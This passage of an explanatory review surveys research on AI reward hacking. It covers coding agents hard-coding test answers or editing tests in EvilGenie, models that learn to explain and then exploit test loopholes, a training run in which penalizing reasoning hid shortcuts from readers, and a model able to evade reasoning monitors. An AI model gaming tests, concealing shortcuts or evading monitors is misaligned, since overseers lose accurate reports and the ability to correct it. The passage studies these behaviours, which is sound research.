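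*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested for cheating more directly. It gave agents a folder containing a hard programming problem, the tests and the program that ran them. An agent could solve the problem, copy the expected answers into its code or edit the tests. AI judges flagged suspicious solutions, and people reviewed them.

Nine of the 154 problems were faulty. Their tests contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several correct answers, so an agent often could not pass them without cheating. The table gives the number of problems on which each company's own coding agent wrote answers to particular tests into its program or read them from the test file.

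| Agent and model | 145 sound problems | 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 |

The agents seldom cheated on problems they had a fair chance of solving. Nine problems is a small sample, but the contrast fits the idea that agents turn to exploits when they can't succeed honestly.

Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend in cheating over time in a comparison that also included later models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Cheating declined only among Anthropic's reasoning models. Because the problems stayed the same while the models improved, the researchers could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks.

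Claude Sonnet 4 also used shortcuts on 30 of the sound problems, such as solving small inputs properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Three of these shortcuts also passed the hidden tests, because those tests didn't cover the cases where the program failed. Counting shortcuts by failed hidden tests would miss these subtler ones.

### Crude habits in small models

If subtlety depends on capability, weak models should rely on cruder tricks, and there is some evidence that they do. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained models of many sizes on the preferences of simulated raters. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, learned to open nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of these answers were truthful, so the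 phrase seems to have earned reward whatever came after it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

A model's size only partly explains how subtle its exploits are. The Llama models in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study, including one with just a billion parameters, had only mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly". A larger model can still learn a crude trick if its judge rewards one. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories by a 4-billion-parameter policy shared the same opening line when the policy's score peaked.

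### How tests differ from raters

Most of this evidence concerns automatic tests or simulated judges, and people fail in different ways. A test's result doesn't depend on how readable the program is, but a person who can't follow the code has to rely on whatever she can still check. Evidence from tests therefore misses one of the main reasons to expect capability to help an exploit, which is that better models produce work that people find harder to assess. Tests also have weaknesses that people lack. For example, a program can pass a test by using a table of memorized answers, which a rater would notice if she read the code.

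Direct evidence about people is sparse. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, larger models with the same chat training were more persuasive, but those models were told to persuade. In the rerun of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, a newer model did not show the original reward hacking, though its instructions had changed too. Neither result shows how a rater's false positive rate changes as the policy improves. Measuring that would require training models of several sizes on the same raters' approval, then comparing how often people accept each model's mistakes. The tasks would need to be about equally hard for each model, because the strongest might solve nearly all of a shared set and leave few mistakes to compare.

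### When a model starts to predict its evaluator

A model that can work out what its evaluator checks has an advantage over one that only repeats a rewarded habit. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied how this ability develops. They trained models on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass every comparison with the right answer by returning an object defined as equal to anything. A program counted as an exploit if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests but less than 10% on a complete set of tests.

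At intervals during training, the researchers showed each model a fixed set of such programs and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and, if it would pass without solving the problem, how. Two AI judges graded the answers. The table shows how Qwen models of three sizes did at the end of training.

| Parameters | Exploits the model could explain on all three questions | Its own answers that exploited the tests |
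|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this pattern as threshold-like, but with only three model sizes, it could equally be a steep but gradual rise. The smallest model may also have explained the exploits badly because it was worse at explaining code in general. The result runs opposite to the trend in SpecBench, probably because these models were trained for many steps on tests with loopholes that a capable model could learn to exploit for reward. SpecBench's agents had no further training on the tests they faced.

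In the 14-billion-parameter model, the abilities developed in a consistent order. It began to assess whether programs were correct at about step 27 and to predict the test results at about step 47. It could explain the loopholes from about step 103, but did not exploit them regularly until about step 164. Its score on the three questions also predicted later exploitation. When a model exploited the tests in fewer than 5% of its answers but scored highly on the questions, its rate of exploitation 20 steps later averaged 37%.

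The researchers then switched a model that had already learned to exploit the flawed tests to the complete set. Its rate of exploitation fell from 40% to 3%, but it could still explain the loopholes about as well as before. When they brought back the flawed tests, the model was exploiting them regularly again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Rewarding honest work had suppressed the exploits without removing the model's ability to produce them, so their low frequency was poor evidence that it lacked that ability.

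One weakness of these measurements is that the questions mentioned limited tests and asked how a program might pass them. A model could do well by responding to these hints, even if it doesn't think about the tests in its ordinary work. About a third of the understanding of loopholes that the questions brought out did not appear in the model's written reasoning.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

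Training can make exploits less visible even when the model is no more capable. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why the company does not penalize what a model writes while reasoning.

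*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same.

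If total shortcuts rose in line with those signs, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Anyone judging the run by the words the model used would have thought it had largely stopped cheating.

This is a clear case of selection making an exploit subtler without anyone intending it, and the model need not have planned any concealment. Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut earned less reward, so training made such reasoning rarer, much as Ofria's organisms came to replicate slowly only when he was testing them. The shortcuts became harder to spot only for someone reading the reasoning, and a person who inspected the solutions might have found them as easily as before.

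A newer model's violations can also be less frequent but harder to detect. According to OpenAI's 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the model was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions, but under adversarial conditions it could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it is stronger evidence that the model can do this than that it tends to.

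### Selected policies that plan around their raters

If selection produces a model that predicts its raters and chooses its answers accordingly, the distinction between blind selection and deliberate manipulation becomes less clear. The model could then devise exploits itself, including misleading arguments that no training run had ever sampled. The limits of local search that critics describe would make such a model harder for training to find, but would not restrict the exploits it could devise afterwards.

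When raters differ, selection can favour policies that predict each rater's taste. Suppose a confident tone gains 0.4 points with 60% of raters and loses 0.4 with the rest. A policy that always sounds confident gains 0.08 points on average. One that predicts the rater's taste correctly 80% of the time, and sounds confident only when it expects to gain, averages 0.16. This advantage doesn't require planning, since a rule linking favourite colours to ratings was enough for Williams and colleagues' chatbot. Planning helps mainly with unfamiliar raters or tasks, for which the policy has no ready-made rule. Training on a wide variety of tasks creates many such situations. Pooling raters in one reward model removes the reward for predicting individuals, though the policy can still gain by predicting which responses the reward model will score highly.

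Beigi and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can produce something like this. Late in training, one model wrote in its reasoning that its program did not solve the problem, then continued, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." If that reasoning guided the choice, this was a planned exploit. The researchers also identified patterns in the model's internal activity that accompanied good answers to their three questions. Removing these patterns reduced exploitation by 26 percentage points but barely changed ordinary coding accuracy (61% to 59%). The patterns seem to contribute to the behaviour, although removing them also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests.

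Their other evidence is more ambiguous. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one, which it could explain 12 to 17 steps before it used it heavily. This looks like planning around a new evaluator, but selection could also have shifted the model's behaviour step by step, since nobody told it about the change and it kept receiving rewards throughout. A more telling experiment would stop training and describe a new set of tests to the model. It should adjust at once if it plans around its evaluator, and carry on as before if it has only learned a habit.

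The case that models plan around human raters is weaker. Sycophancy requires only a habit of agreeing, and the scratchpads in Williams and colleagues' experiment were weak evidence either way. Raters also vary more than a set of tests with three loopholes, and a policy gets only occasional evidence of what a particular rater overlooks. But language models learn a lot about how people think before any rater judges them, so training may only need to make them more likely to use that knowledge.

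Developers can remove an instruction to manipulate from a prompt, but a tendency to plan that came from selection would stay with the model in every conversation until further training removed it. The tendency would also be harder to detect. Researchers look for planning partly by reading what models write before they answer, and Google's accident shows that training can make those signs rarer while the behaviour they reveal becomes more common.
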